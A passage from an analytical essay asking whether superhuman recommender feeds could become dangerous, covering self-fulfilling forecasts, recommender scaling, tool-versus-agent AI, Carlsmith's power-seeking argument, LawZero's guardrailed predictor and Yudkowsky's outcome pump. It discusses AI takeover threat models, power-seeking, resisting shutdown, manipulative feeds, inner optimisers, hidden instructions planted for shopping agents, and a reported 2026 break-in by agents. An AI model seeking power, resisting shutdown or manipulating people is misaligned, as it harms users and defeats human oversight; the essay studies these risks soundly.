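If the feed starts by forecasting that 10% of viewers will be interested in the diet, 18% become interested. Raising the forecast to 18% brings the result to 24.4%, and raising it to 24.4% brings the result to 29.5%. The forecasts keep rising towards 50%, a *fixed point* where the forecast and the result agree, because 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. A forecast of 50% is accurate, although only 10% of viewers would have been interested without the feed's influence.

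*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes the same sort of drift in the Predict-O-Matic. Its users ask a question repeatedly, the machine learns how people reacted to its last answer, and eventually it finds an answer that stays true after people react to it. The machine doesn't need a concept of itself for this to happen. A machine that could model people well enough might predict this whole process and give the final answer at once.

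There can be several fixed points. An old paper on election polls found that a pollster can always publish at least one forecast that will come true without changing the winner. There may also be forecasts that would come true only because publishing them changes the winner. A machine that selects forecasts only for accuracy has no basis for favoring the harmless one.

One proposed remedy is to have the system predict what would happen if everyone ignored its answer. That might work for a forecaster, but it can't be fully applied to a feed, because a recommendation that everyone ignores is useless. The feed could at least estimate what people would have watched without its help, and its owner could compare that with what they actually watched.

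In the 2021 debate, people imagined YouTube showing millions of viewers a video that said a company's share price was about to crash. Many of them would sell, and the price would crash. Each recommendation has little influence compared with advice to a president, but YouTube reported at the time that it had two billion users and a billion hours of viewing a day, 70% of it from recommendations. One participant thought that a feed would learn only local tricks, such as showing a particular viewer a heated political clip that leads them to watch several more. Learning that a polarised society watches more YouTube would, they thought, take a different sort of reasoning. Another replied that a system could become very good at modelling and influencing individual viewers without ever reasoning that way.

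The diet feed uses simple arithmetic and is far from being an AGI. So the comparison with the Predict-O-Matic better supports the claim that predictions can be dangerous at scale than the claim that a recommender will become generally intelligent. The comparison also depends on how engineers train the system. Demski argues in *Partial Agency* that ordinary training on past examples does little to encourage a predictor to manipulate future ones.

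### Objections to the argument

Watch data may be a poor way to teach planning. A critic of Hoang's view pointed out that training on titles, channels and viewing statistics rewards clever plans in the physical world only if the system is already intelligent enough to make them. Someone who wanted to teach planning would start with easy problems and gradually make them harder, which a feed doesn't do. Hoang's side can reply that the videos themselves contain a lot of information about the world, including people making and carrying out plans. But the presence of that information doesn't mean the system is rewarded for using it. A system that recommends a fourth boiler video already gets plenty of clicks, and a much deeper understanding of plumbing might add only a few more.

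The same critic expected the engineers to stop enlarging the model once the improvements ended, because they want more viewing and are content to exploit surface patterns. Whether that happens before AGI depends on how viewing changes with model size. If a larger model always brings noticeably more viewing, a company could keep paying for larger models until it had an AGI without ever intending to build one. If viewing barely increases over a wide range of model sizes, the company will stop there, even if still larger models would bring enormous gains.

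A company trying to build AGI also seems likely to succeed before one trying to sell advertisements. Even sympathetic participants in the 2021 debate accepted this, and later events have strengthened the point. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI achievements includes a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux. Both came from OpenAI, and nothing on the list came from a recommender. Kuaishou's engineers complain in the *OneRec Technical Report* of a "widening gap" between recommenders and mainstream AI. Hoang's description of recommenders as the most sophisticated maximisers is therefore out of date. Recommenders could still become AGIs later, but other AGIs would probably exist by then.

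The last objection is to the logic of Hoang's claim that dismissing the danger from recommenders was at least as great a mistake as dismissing the danger from AGI. Somebody argued that an AGI can by definition do everything a recommender can do and more, so the case for fearing recommenders can't be the stronger one. Hoang softened his wording and explained that he had meant that nothing prevents a recommender from becoming an AGI.

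The objection is right about two systems in the same position, but a system's position also affects how much harm it can do. An AGI on an isolated computer can do less harm than the same AGI in charge of a feed with two billion users. A recommender that became an AGI would therefore be more worrying than most AGIs, but this doesn't make a recommender more likely to become one. Hoang also argues, without assuming AGI, that recommenders distract people from the world's most serious problems.

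### The cost of a very large recommender

A commenter in the 2021 debate thought a recommender would become too expensive to run well before it got close to AGI. Using GPT-3 cost about 6 cents per 1,000 *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The commenter guessed that a powerful AI would need a model several orders of magnitude larger, which might cost 6 cents per token. At that price, a 100-token request would cost $6. YouTube creators earned 1 to 3 cents per ad view, and YouTube's own income per view might be a few times higher.

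The commenter also considered a more modest step, to a model 100 times larger. If computing already uses about a third of the recommender's revenue, revenue would have to grow roughly 30-fold just to pay for the larger model. The commenter found it hard to imagine advertisements so appealing that viewers would spend that much more, but then became less sure, because GPT-3 was about 100 times larger than GPT-2 and much better.

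These sums assume a constant price of computing, but that price has fallen steeply. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI task at least fourfold each year. The prices that companies charge for a given level of performance have fallen faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in one estimate they cite and 13 in another. The table applies two rates of decline to the commenter's guess. The slower rate is fourfold in each of the five years since 2021, or 4⁵ = 1,024 in total. The faster rate is fourfold for two years and tenfold for the next three, or 4² × 10³ = 16,000.

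| | Cost per token | Cost of a 100-token request |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 guess | 6 cents | $6 |
| 2026, slower fall | 0.006 cents | 0.6 cents |
| 2026, faster fall | 0.0004 cents | 0.04 cents |

If an ad view still brings in 1 to 3 cents, the commenter's imaginary system is no longer absurd. At the slower rate, it would break even if one request in five led to an ad view at 3 cents, or three in five at 1 cent. At the faster rate, one in 27 would be enough even at 1 cent. Writing out a chain of reasoning before each recommendation might use 1,000 tokens instead of 100, which would multiply the costs by ten and make the system unprofitable again at the slower rate.

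The 30-fold problem has also shrunk. At the slower rate, a model 100 times larger than the one YouTube used in 2021 would now cost about a tenth as much to run as YouTube's model did then. A company that waited about three years and four months could run the larger model for the original price.

However, the price of the small model has fallen just as fast. A company that can afford the large one will still ask whether it brings in enough extra viewing to justify the difference in price. Cheaper computing has greatly weakened the objection about cost, but not the one about diminishing returns, which depends on what happens when engineers build larger recommenders.

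### Recommenders since 2025

Kuaishou's OneRec system replaces the usual two steps, a rough selection followed by a careful ranking, with one neural network. The engineers give every video three codes that run from coarse to fine, like a country, a town and a street. The network reads a person's viewing history and generates the codes of the next video, as a language model generates the next word. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) explains that the network can also produce a whole session's list at once instead of scoring videos one by one.

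OneRec uses ten times as much computation as the model it replaced, but costs only 10.6% as much to run as the old pipeline. This is possible because the old pipeline used more than half of its resources to store and move data, and its ranking models used only about a ninth of their chips' capacity. In live tests, OneRec raised time spent in Kuaishou's main app by 0.54% and in a lighter version of the app by 1.24%. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a larger successor with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Its prediction errors fell smoothly as the model grew, and it raised time spent in the two apps by a further 0.467% and 0.741%.

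So the engineers haven't yet reached the plateau that Hoang's critics expected. Gains of a fraction of a percent are valuable to a company of that size, and they have been enough to keep the model growing. But the first report claims a regular relationship between size and performance only "within certain boundaries", and 8 billion parameters is not many compared with the 1.6 trillion in a language model Google published in early 2021, although that model used only some of them at a time. Speed is also a constraint. Kuaishou's system has to handle over 400,000 requests a second and answer each within half a second, which leaves little time for computation.

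The same team's *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether watch data can teach a system to think. The team concluded that OneRec couldn't develop reasoning by itself. It had learned only from sequences of items, which show what people watched and in what order but contain no chain of thought. This supports the objection about watch data, at least for models of this size.

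The engineers therefore combined the video codes with ordinary language, so that a model could connect a code with a description of the video and write down its reasoning before recommending anything. At first this brought no significant benefit. The team blamed the model's poor grasp of the codes' meaning and its badly organised reasoning, and designed OneReason to correct both. OneReason learns what an item is, how items are related and how a person's interests develop over time, and then uses this to recommend. The report notes that a viewer's intentions are never directly visible, so the system has to infer them.

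OneReason does better on several of Kuaishou's business benchmarks when it reasons first. This gives Hoang some support, because it suggests that understanding people and products helps to predict what people will choose. OneReason also keeps its general abilities compared with Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model of similar size. But that generality came from training on language, not from training a recommender on clicks until it learned to reason about the world. When the engineers trained the model on all kinds of recommendation together using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, reasoning first did worse than answering directly. Reasoning first helped only when they trained on one kind at a time, so they trained specialist models and then merged them.

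YouTube's PLUM is another recommender that builds on language models. X's ranker, by contrast, uses only the architecture of Grok-1 and has none of that language model's knowledge. So a feed reported to "run on" a chatbot's technology may or may not have broad knowledge.

Recommenders are also starting to serve software agents that act for people. Abdollahpouri and colleagues, who work at Spotify, expect a person to leave a decision to an agent when the person's wishes are easy to state, the result is easy to check and little is at stake. Reordering printer paper meets all three conditions, but choosing a film or planning a honeymoon doesn't. A recommender serving such an agent would be judged by whether it finds paper of the right size at the right price, which requires accurate product data more than insight into human nature. Sellers may try to fool the agent with inflated descriptions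 or hidden instructions.

In this arrangement the general intelligence is mostly in the agent, and the recommender can remain a narrow service that the agent consults. Video feeds, which Hoang worries about most, are among the things people are least likely to delegate to an agent. But other researchers are turning the recommender itself into an agent that has memory and can plan, which would bring it closer to what Hoang has in mind.

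### Can a recommender be highly capable and still narrow?

A recommender can do the job that most feeds do today without being generally intelligent. No person could choose ten clips from a billion in half a second, so recommenders already beat people at this task, though they are useless at almost everything else. They may also have less left to learn than Hoang supposes. Whether someone watches the next clip depends partly on chance events, such as the doorbell ringing, that no knowledge of politics or psychology would help to predict. If most of the remaining errors are of this kind, a recommender could get close to the best possible score without understanding very much.

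A feed can also rely on the understanding of the people who make the videos. It only has to learn from billions of trials which clips hold which viewers' attention, and it can do that without a model of why a speech is moving or how a conspiracy theory exploits loneliness. A system could influence people powerfully in this way with a shallow model of the world. The persuader in the previous section is easier to imagine choosing from other people's work than writing its own.

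The answer changes if "highly capable" means recommending what would be best for someone over many years. Such a system would need to understand health, work, friendship and much else, so it could hardly be narrow. Hoang seems to have this in mind when he says that a near-perfect recommender is far out of reach and that building one is "essentially solving AGI safety". He also suggests that aligning recommenders may be harder than aligning AGI, because people would have to specify the right objective without an AGI to help them, while video makers adapted to every change in the algorithm. But a company can make a great deal of money from a recommender that falls far short of this, so commercial pressure won't necessarily push anyone to build such a broad system.

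OneReason points to a more likely route than the one Hoang described. A company can take a model that already has broad abilities and train it to recommend. If the original model was an AGI and kept its abilities, the recommender would also be an AGI, even though its job was narrow. This route doesn't depend on watch time producing general intelligence, so the objections about watch data and diminishing returns don't apply. The company would still need a reason to use such an expensive model to choose videos, and it could save money by using the large model to train a smaller one limited to what the job required.

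## The case that a takeover needs an agent

A recommender that started out as a general model could encode a lot of information about the world without trying to control any of it. The second position, that a takeover needs an agent, came from an argument about map software.

### Tools and services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI), a research group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his complaint that the institute neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example was Google Maps, which was far better than he was at planning routes but had no "utility" that it was trying to maximise. As LessWrong's *Tool AI* summarises it, Google Maps plots a route and leaves the driving to the user. The question-answering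 program Watson could work as an agent or a tool. It gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its best few answers with scores and let a person choose.

Karnofsky thought an AGI could work this way too, and that this "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* quotes the prediction and two replies to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that tool AI is neither simple to build nor the obvious route to AGI, and the writer Gwern Branwen replied that tools would be less intelligent and less efficient than agents.

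A feed resembles Google Maps in that it displays options and a person picks one. But map software ranks routes mainly by how long the drive will take, which hardly depends on whether the driver likes the route, while X's ranker scores a post by how the person who sees it will react. A satnav that ranked routes the way X ranks posts would favour whichever route the driver was most likely to accept, or the one most likely to bring them back to the app tomorrow, even if the drive took longer. It would still be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because the driver would still decide which route to take.

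Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extended the idea from single programs to a whole economy. He thought that studies of superintelligence had modelled AI on an idealised human decision-maker, a mind pursuing its own utility. He preferred to ask how people produce AI systems and what the systems do. His slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), set out the argument in steps. AI systems come from research and development, which consists of tasks that people can automate. Automated research then improves the technology that does the research. The result is "comprehensive AI services", a service for every task people want done, including building new services. A hospital might use one service to read scans, another to schedule nurses and a third to commission a program for a rare disease. The full set of services could do whatever an AGI could do, but no single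 service would be an AGI.

Drexler accepted that people would build agents, but he called them "a class of service-providing products" and denied that progress depends on them (quoted in Pablo, 2022). On this view, a superhuman video feed would be one more service, with no goal beyond ranking videos. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated.

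However, services can together act as an agent. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning. One program predicts how a plan will affect earnings, and another generates plans for which the first predicts high earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would call a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks. Together the programs plan to raise earnings, although none of them has that goal on its own.

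A feed is part of a similar combination of software and people. The ranker predicts users' reactions, tests compare one version with another, and managers set the next year's goals. Carlsmith counts a company as a human agent as long as people are a central part of it, so a feed run this way doesn't yet pose the danger he has in mind. That would change if software took over the managers' role.

### Carlsmith's three conditions

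Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to over 10%. The systems he worries about meet three conditions. They have *advanced capability*, meaning they "outperform the best humans on some set of tasks" that bring significant power when done well. They engage in *agentic planning*, meaning they use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have *strategic awareness*, meaning those models are accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the answers in its plans.

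The argument that these systems would seek power starts from the fact that power helps with almost any objective. Suppose a system plans how to achieve an objective its designers didn't intend, and can see that money, computing power or freedom from interference would help. Carlsmith argues that, by default, it then has a reason to get them. He answers the objection that plenty of intelligent people aren't hungry for power by saying that this depends on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Even simple programs can learn to take control of useful resources. When OpenAI trained two teams of them to play hide-and-seek, they learned to seize and lock the blocks and ramps in their simulated world, although they were rewarded only for hiding or finding.

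The argument depends on all three conditions. Without advanced capability, a system might scheme, but people could probably stop it. Without planning, it wouldn't choose actions for their later effects. Without strategic awareness, it couldn't tell that gaining power would help it reach its goals. AlphaGo, for example, plans many moves ahead, but it models only the game of Go.

Carlsmith's example of harm without power-seeking is a program that runs an electricity grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, sends power to only one of two towns during certain storms. This could do a lot of damage, but the program doesn't hide the fault or resist the engineers who come to fix it. The program can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, so Carlsmith finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's whole future. The same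 reasoning applies to a harmful feed that makes no plans, since its owner can change it at any time. This argument assumes that the owner notices the harm and wants to stop it, which is less certain for a profitable feed than for a failing grid.

The unintended actions by AI systems that made news in 2026 generally involved systems with tools and long tasks. In July, for example, agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The evaluator METR examined the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026).

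Carlsmith calls the link between planning and power-seeking an empirical hypothesis, and lists it among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. In a footnote he sketches a version of the argument that doesn't mention planning. If a system reliably brings about some outcome in many different circumstances, it may still bring about that outcome in a new circumstance where this requires gaining power. He thinks the argument is stronger when it relies on planning, but the footnote leaves open the possibility that a takeover doesn't strictly need an agent.

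### Which conditions a superhuman recommender would meet

Carlsmith's list of powerful tasks includes "persuasion/manipulation", along with scientific research, engineering and military strategy. A system has to excel at only "some set" of these tasks, and he says it doesn't have to be an AGI. So the persuader from the earlier comparison of five systems, which was superhuman at persuasion and ignorant of everything else, meets the first condition.

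A superhuman feed might not meet Carlsmith's criteria. Holding attention isn't on his list, and a feed that was better than every television scheduler at keeping people watching wouldn't necessarily be better than a good campaign manager at changing their votes. Carlsmith also requires that a system be able to automate its tasks almost completely. When a feed only selects videos, the people who make them still do much of the persuading.

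The second condition is harder to apply. A system that only outputs a list can still meet it, since Carlsmith counts some systems that only answer questions as agentic planners. So can a system that plans in order to choose a single action. He counts AlphaGo and, as far as he understands them, various self-driving cars, but not thermostats. X's ranker, which looks only one reaction ahead, is somewhere between these cases, and the long-horizon system in the two-clip example comes closer to planning.

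The strategic awareness condition rules out almost every recommender. A recommender may predict a teenager's next tap extremely well without representing the data centre it runs in or the people who could switch it off.

| System | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video feed | No | Weak at most | No |
| Long-horizon feed | Not necessarily | To some degree | No |
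| Persuader | Yes | Depends on how it works | No |
| Recommender built on a language model | Not so far | Weak at most | Some of the knowledge, but no sign of its use in plans |
| Planner | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Recommenders built on language models, such as Kuaishou's OneReason, make the last column less certain. Carlsmith observes that training on large amounts of internet text makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its own situation. Such a model may be able to explain what happens when an operator shuts a program down. But Carlsmith requires a system to use this knowledge in its plans, and a model that can explain shutdown isn't necessarily planning to avoid it.

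Carlsmith gives three reasons why the missing conditions, planning and awareness, might appear without anyone intending them. They are useful for many tasks, the most efficient way to build a capable system may produce them, and they may emerge as by-products when training makes a system sophisticated enough. He gives most weight to the first reason. Judged by usefulness, they are unlikely to emerge in a feed, because a system doesn't need to understand who controls its servers to choose a clip in half a second. Carlsmith includes "predicting human responses" among the tasks that don't seem to need either condition, at least at current levels of performance. He also warns that people are bad at guessing which abilities a task requires. For example, they might have expected a program to need high-level planning to play the strategy game *StarCraft* well, but it was unclear whether the program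 that did so planned in that sense at all.

Like Genewein and colleagues, Carlsmith thinks a myopic system would have less reason to hoard resources, and he adds that it would have less reason to deceive people. But he expects people to want long-term tasks automated, and he doubts that designers who only search for whatever performs well can be sure what time horizon the resulting system will have. Companies that want their feeds to keep subscribers for years already want a long-term task automated.

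### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montréal led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build a highly intelligent system that is not an agent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would explain and predict events but not act on them, and people could use it for research or to check what other AI systems were about to do.

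*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into three parts, each of which comes in degrees. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, *goal-directedness* is its preference for some outcomes over others, and *intelligence* is its ability to learn and reason. LawZero wants to increase intelligence while restricting affordances and goal-directedness.

Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate goal-directedness with a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories. It has no goal if its makers train it only to fit the data, but it has a preference if they artificially give one category double weight. By the same reasoning, the part of X's ranker that estimates the probability of a like or a reply needn't have a goal, but the formula that weights some reactions more than others adds one. Fornasiere and colleagues don't draw this comparison, though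 they mention the influence of recommendation algorithms on public discourse as a cautionary example in a footnote.

The fullest account of why a Scientist AI should be safe is by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their predictor assigns probabilities to statements, and its target is a *Bayesian posterior*, the set of probabilities that a perfect reasoner would hold after seeing the data:

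Pₙ(statement) = P₀(statement | Dₙ)

P₀ is the *prior*, which gives the probabilities before any data, and Dₙ is a fixed set of n observations. As an invented example, suppose a phone has a 50% chance of being waterproof. A reviewer will call it waterproof 90% of the time if it is, and 30% of the time if it isn't. After one reviewer calls it waterproof, the probability that it is rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. A second, independent reviewer who agrees raises it to 90%.

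In the example, the data record that a reviewer called the phone waterproof, not that the phone is waterproof. Bengio and colleagues want to rewrite most of the training data in this way, so that the predictor treats what people say as evidence to explain. They hope it will then learn about human goals, lies and flattery without imitating them. Only the posterior gets a perfect score on the training objective. A predictor that matches the posterior is honest in the sense that its answers depend on the prior and the data, and never on what effects they might have. It can still be wrong, for example if both reviewers had copied the same advertisement.

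Training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that nothing in it may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the actual, expected or desired effects of people using its answers. This applies both to adjustments during a training run and to the choice between saved versions of the predictor. The predictor may learn to forecast the effects of its own answers, but it never gets a better score for causing them.

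Formally, the rule is that training must treat a predictor the same as its counterpart with future outcomes swapped, if the prior treats those outcomes as equally likely. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a point moving left or right along a number line, where forecasting a step to the right makes that step more likely. A predictor with a hidden goal of moving the point to 5 would forecast "right" whenever the point was below 5 and "left" whenever it was above. Swapping left and right would turn this into a plan to reach −5, so a predictor that the swap leaves unchanged can't follow either plan. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such a predictor could still steer the point towards zero, because zero stays in place when left and right are swapped.

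Sometimes several forecasts would each come true if published, as with the Predict-O-Matic. In that case, ordinary code outside the predictor chooses between them using explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

### The guardrail

The same outer code contains a *guardrail*. Before releasing an answer, it asks the predictor how likely a specified harm would be if it released the answer and how likely if it withheld it. It then compares the two on a scale called log-odds:

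increase in risk = ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

The guardrail compares p, the probability of harm if it releases an answer, with q, the probability if it doesn't. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by a set limit or more, the system gives no prediction. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and the probability of harm is 1% without the answer. The system releases an answer that raises the probability to 1.2%, because the log-odds increase by only about 0.18. It withholds an answer that raises the probability to 3%, which increases the log-odds by about 1.12.

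A guardrail like this relies on the predictor to estimate danger, so if the predictor understated the danger of its own answers, all of them could pass. Most of the safety argument is about how likely training is to produce such a predictor.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many coordinated errors. In one example, a predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each, or 10,000 in all. Suppose only 1% of predictors would make any given error. If the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

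The paper gives that number only as an illustration, and the number depends heavily on a predictor's errors being independent from one reply to the next. If a single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise slow manipulation, made a predictor misjudge all 10,000 replies, the dangerous share could be as large as the share of predictors with that blind spot.

The theorem itself doesn't assume independence. It groups predictors into bands according to how far they are from the honest posterior and compares the predictors within each band. Its conclusion is a simple bound:

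probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If one predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the chance of getting one is at most one in a million. The proof is short because a limit that holds in every band also holds for the average over all bands. Showing that C and R are small is the hard part.

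R is arguably small because very few of the many ways to be slightly wrong serve a particular harmful plan. C is arguably also small, because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards such a plan and so could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

### What the proof assumes and leaves out

Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could show that a claimed value was too low by training many predictors and finding too many dangerous ones, but a failed search wouldn't prove that the value was right. The argument also depends on two assumptions. The first is that nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the predictor towards some result. The second is that the honest posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail. This could be false even if every answer stayed within the limit, because many small increases in risk can add up. The paper specifies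 what rewriting the data must achieve but doesn't supply a finished method for doing it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem covers only the danger that the predictor develops a hidden goal of its own. It doesn't cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, people who use an honest predictor to do harm, or agents that other engineers build around it.

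Building such an agent takes little ingenuity. Bengio and colleagues explain in their 2025 proposal that someone could ask the predictor how to achieve a goal, follow the answer, report what happened and ask again. The loop as a whole would pursue the goal, even though the predictor would only be answering questions. A video company could run a similar loop by asking, for each viewer, which clip would keep that person watching longest. The feed would maximise watch time even if every answer were honest. The guardrail would block this only if someone had specified the resulting harm in advance and the predictor could predict it.

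### A goal-seeker inside the predictor

The most direct objection to the argument is that a system trained only to predict might develop an *inner optimiser*, a part that searches for ways to achieve a goal nobody gave it. This is one of the dangers in the Predict-O-Matic story. Carlsmith's point about by-products supports the objection, because planning may be so useful for difficult predictions that training produces it without anyone intending it.

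Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter. A harmful plan needs a particular pattern of false answers about safety, and their bound covers all such patterns, whether the errors come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary inaccuracy. A perfectly trained predictor would give no false answers, so the worry applies only to imperfect ones. The predictor also has to give its reasoning in explicit statements, whose probabilities feed into its answer. An inner optimiser would have to appear in those statements or keep making errors that the training objective penalises. They concede that beliefs never expressed in language could escape detection in the statements.

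The bound in this reply is sound, but the dispute is now about the size of C. Coordinated errors are very unlikely to arise by chance, but an inner optimiser would coordinate them. If the most accurate predictors also tend to contain planners, and some of those planners have goals of their own, then ordinary training for accuracy could make dangerous predictors much more common. Bengio and colleagues allow for such an accidental correlation and propose testing for it by checking whether the quantities that guide training also help to identify dangerous predictors among equally accurate ones. Until someone runs that test on a working system, C could be small or large.

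### Clicks as evidence and clicks as reward

Bengio and colleagues wrote their rule for a predictor of their own design, so applying it to a recommender requires inference. The result depends on how the recommender's training uses clicks.

Suppose a ranker learns while it runs, adjusting towards whatever has just drawn a click. Its own selections caused those clicks, and the clicks act as its reward. This breaks the rule outright, and the paper states that its analysis does not cover training a predictor on feedback from the effects of its own outputs.

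Now suppose the company trains each new version on last month's records, only to predict who tapped on what. The records still contain clicks that the old version caused, but the rule makes an exception for this case. The observed effects of one predictor may enter the data for a later training run as long as they count as ordinary evidence, meaning that "this person saw the clip and tapped" is treated as a fact to explain and not as a reward. This step might pass on its own, provided the records also met the paper's other requirements.

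Recommenders rarely satisfy this rule without deliberate effort. The rule forbids selecting a system for the effects of its outputs. A company does this when it compares two versions in an A/B test and keeps the one that drew more clicks or viewing, even if each version learned only from old records. The usual recommender breaks the rule because it is trained on clicks that its own selections caused and then chosen for causing more of them.

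A system designed to be non-agentic can therefore still be trained in a way that leaves it not disinterested. A feed may have no tools, no plans and no awareness that it has an owner, yet selection can shape it as if somebody had planned the result, as with the two myopic versions in the two-clip example. Such selection doesn't give the feed the strategic awareness it would need to seek power, so Carlsmith's reason for doubting that it would attempt a takeover still applies. But LawZero's reason for trusting a predictor not to steer people doesn't apply to the feed. Experiments on hidden incentives could test how much real training rewards steering.

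A company could build a feed that came closer to passing by showing some clips at random to collect less biased records, training on a fixed set of those records, and choosing between versions by how well they predicted records it had held back. It would also have to stop choosing versions by how much extra viewing they produced, which is how it finds out whether a new version makes money.

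## The case that optimisation is dangerous without an agent

The third position on dangerous recommenders is about optimisation in general, which includes choosing between versions of a feed by how much people watch. If a system searches widely for whatever scores best, the option it finds may be dangerous, even if no person or machine intended it to be.

### The outcome pump

The best-known illustration of this claim has no AI in it. Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines an Outcome Pump, a pocket device that contains a tiny time machine. The owner specifies an outcome, and the device keeps resetting time until that outcome occurs. It isn't conscious and makes no plans. It only changes the odds:

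final odds of an outcome ∝ original probability × chance that the pump lets it stand

If the pump resets time with 99% probability when a fair coin lands heads and 1% probability when it lands tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads.

In the essay, the owner uses a wheelchair, and their elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump doesn't understand English, so the owner shows it a photograph of her and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, far from the centre, so the outcome scores very well.

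Suppose, for illustration, that without the pump there is a 20% chance that firefighters will carry her 30 metres away and a 1 in 100,000 chance that an explosion will throw her 100 metres. Otherwise she stays where she is. For every 10 metres she is moved, a mild pump doubles the chance that a future will stand, and a strong pump multiplies it by ten.

| Outcome | No pump | Mild pump | Strong pump |
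|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 80% | 33% | Under 0.001% |
| Firefighters carry her out | 20% | 66% | 0.2% |
| An explosion throws her out | 0.001% | 0.4% | 99.8% |

The mild pump more than triples her chance of rescue, while the strong pump makes the explosion almost certain. One reader of the essay objected that only wishes for very unlikely things are unsafe. The mild pump partly supports this, since a good outcome was already fairly likely and the pump optimised only weakly. The strong pump counts against it, because it almost certainly kills her in the same fire using the same measure.

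Forbidding explosions wouldn't solve the problem, because the owner's mother might fall from an upstairs window and break her neck instead. Yudkowsky thinks people overlook such outcomes because they never consider plans they would find appalling. Nobody has to tell a human rescuer to keep her alive, because the rescuer shares enough of the owner's values. The pump has none of those values, so Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

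The pump has a Regret Button, and it avoids almost every future in which the owner presses the button. In the story, a burning beam falls on the owner before they can reach the button.

Yudkowsky added a note in May 2024 because people were citing the essay as a claim that a superintelligent AI couldn't understand human values. He thinks it obviously could. He meant that human values are complicated, so specifying them as a goal takes a lot of information.

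### Advice that nobody can check

Karnofsky sketched a tool AI as a short program that turns a request into a measure, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and shows the user the action that scores highest, leaving people to carry it out. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Yudkowsky argued that each of these steps involves a hard problem that the sketch leaves out.

A program can't try every possible action, so it has to use shortcuts to find good plans, and the plan it finds depends on which shortcuts it uses. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. It took people 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20. A tool that improved on human plans in general would have to do original research of this kind and write its own code. It would therefore contain a powerful search even if it only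 printed plans.

Having the tool print its plan for people to check isn't simple either. If it proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to check that the protein will fold as predicted. They could require plans to be understandable, but then the tool has to choose its explanations by their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrows from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and takes their own life, so the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. Scoring the tool on good results instead could reward a useful lie, and scoring it on the user's happiness could reward persuading them to take drugs.

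*What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* answers the patient example by saying that a true tool would choose its answer by one process and present it by another, so it wouldn't choose the wording to make the answer come true. Karnofsky suggested something similar in the comments on Yudkowsky's reply. His program would work out a plan, print it by a fixed method and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the plans looked safe, and only then carry one out by other means. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed method could explain a superhuman plan without considering which statements people would misunderstand.

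Separating the answer from its presentation removes the incentive in the patient example, but it leaves people with plans they may not be able to check. It can't help an engagement-based feed in the same way, because the feed has no answer independent of the viewer's expected reaction.

### Veedrac's paperclips

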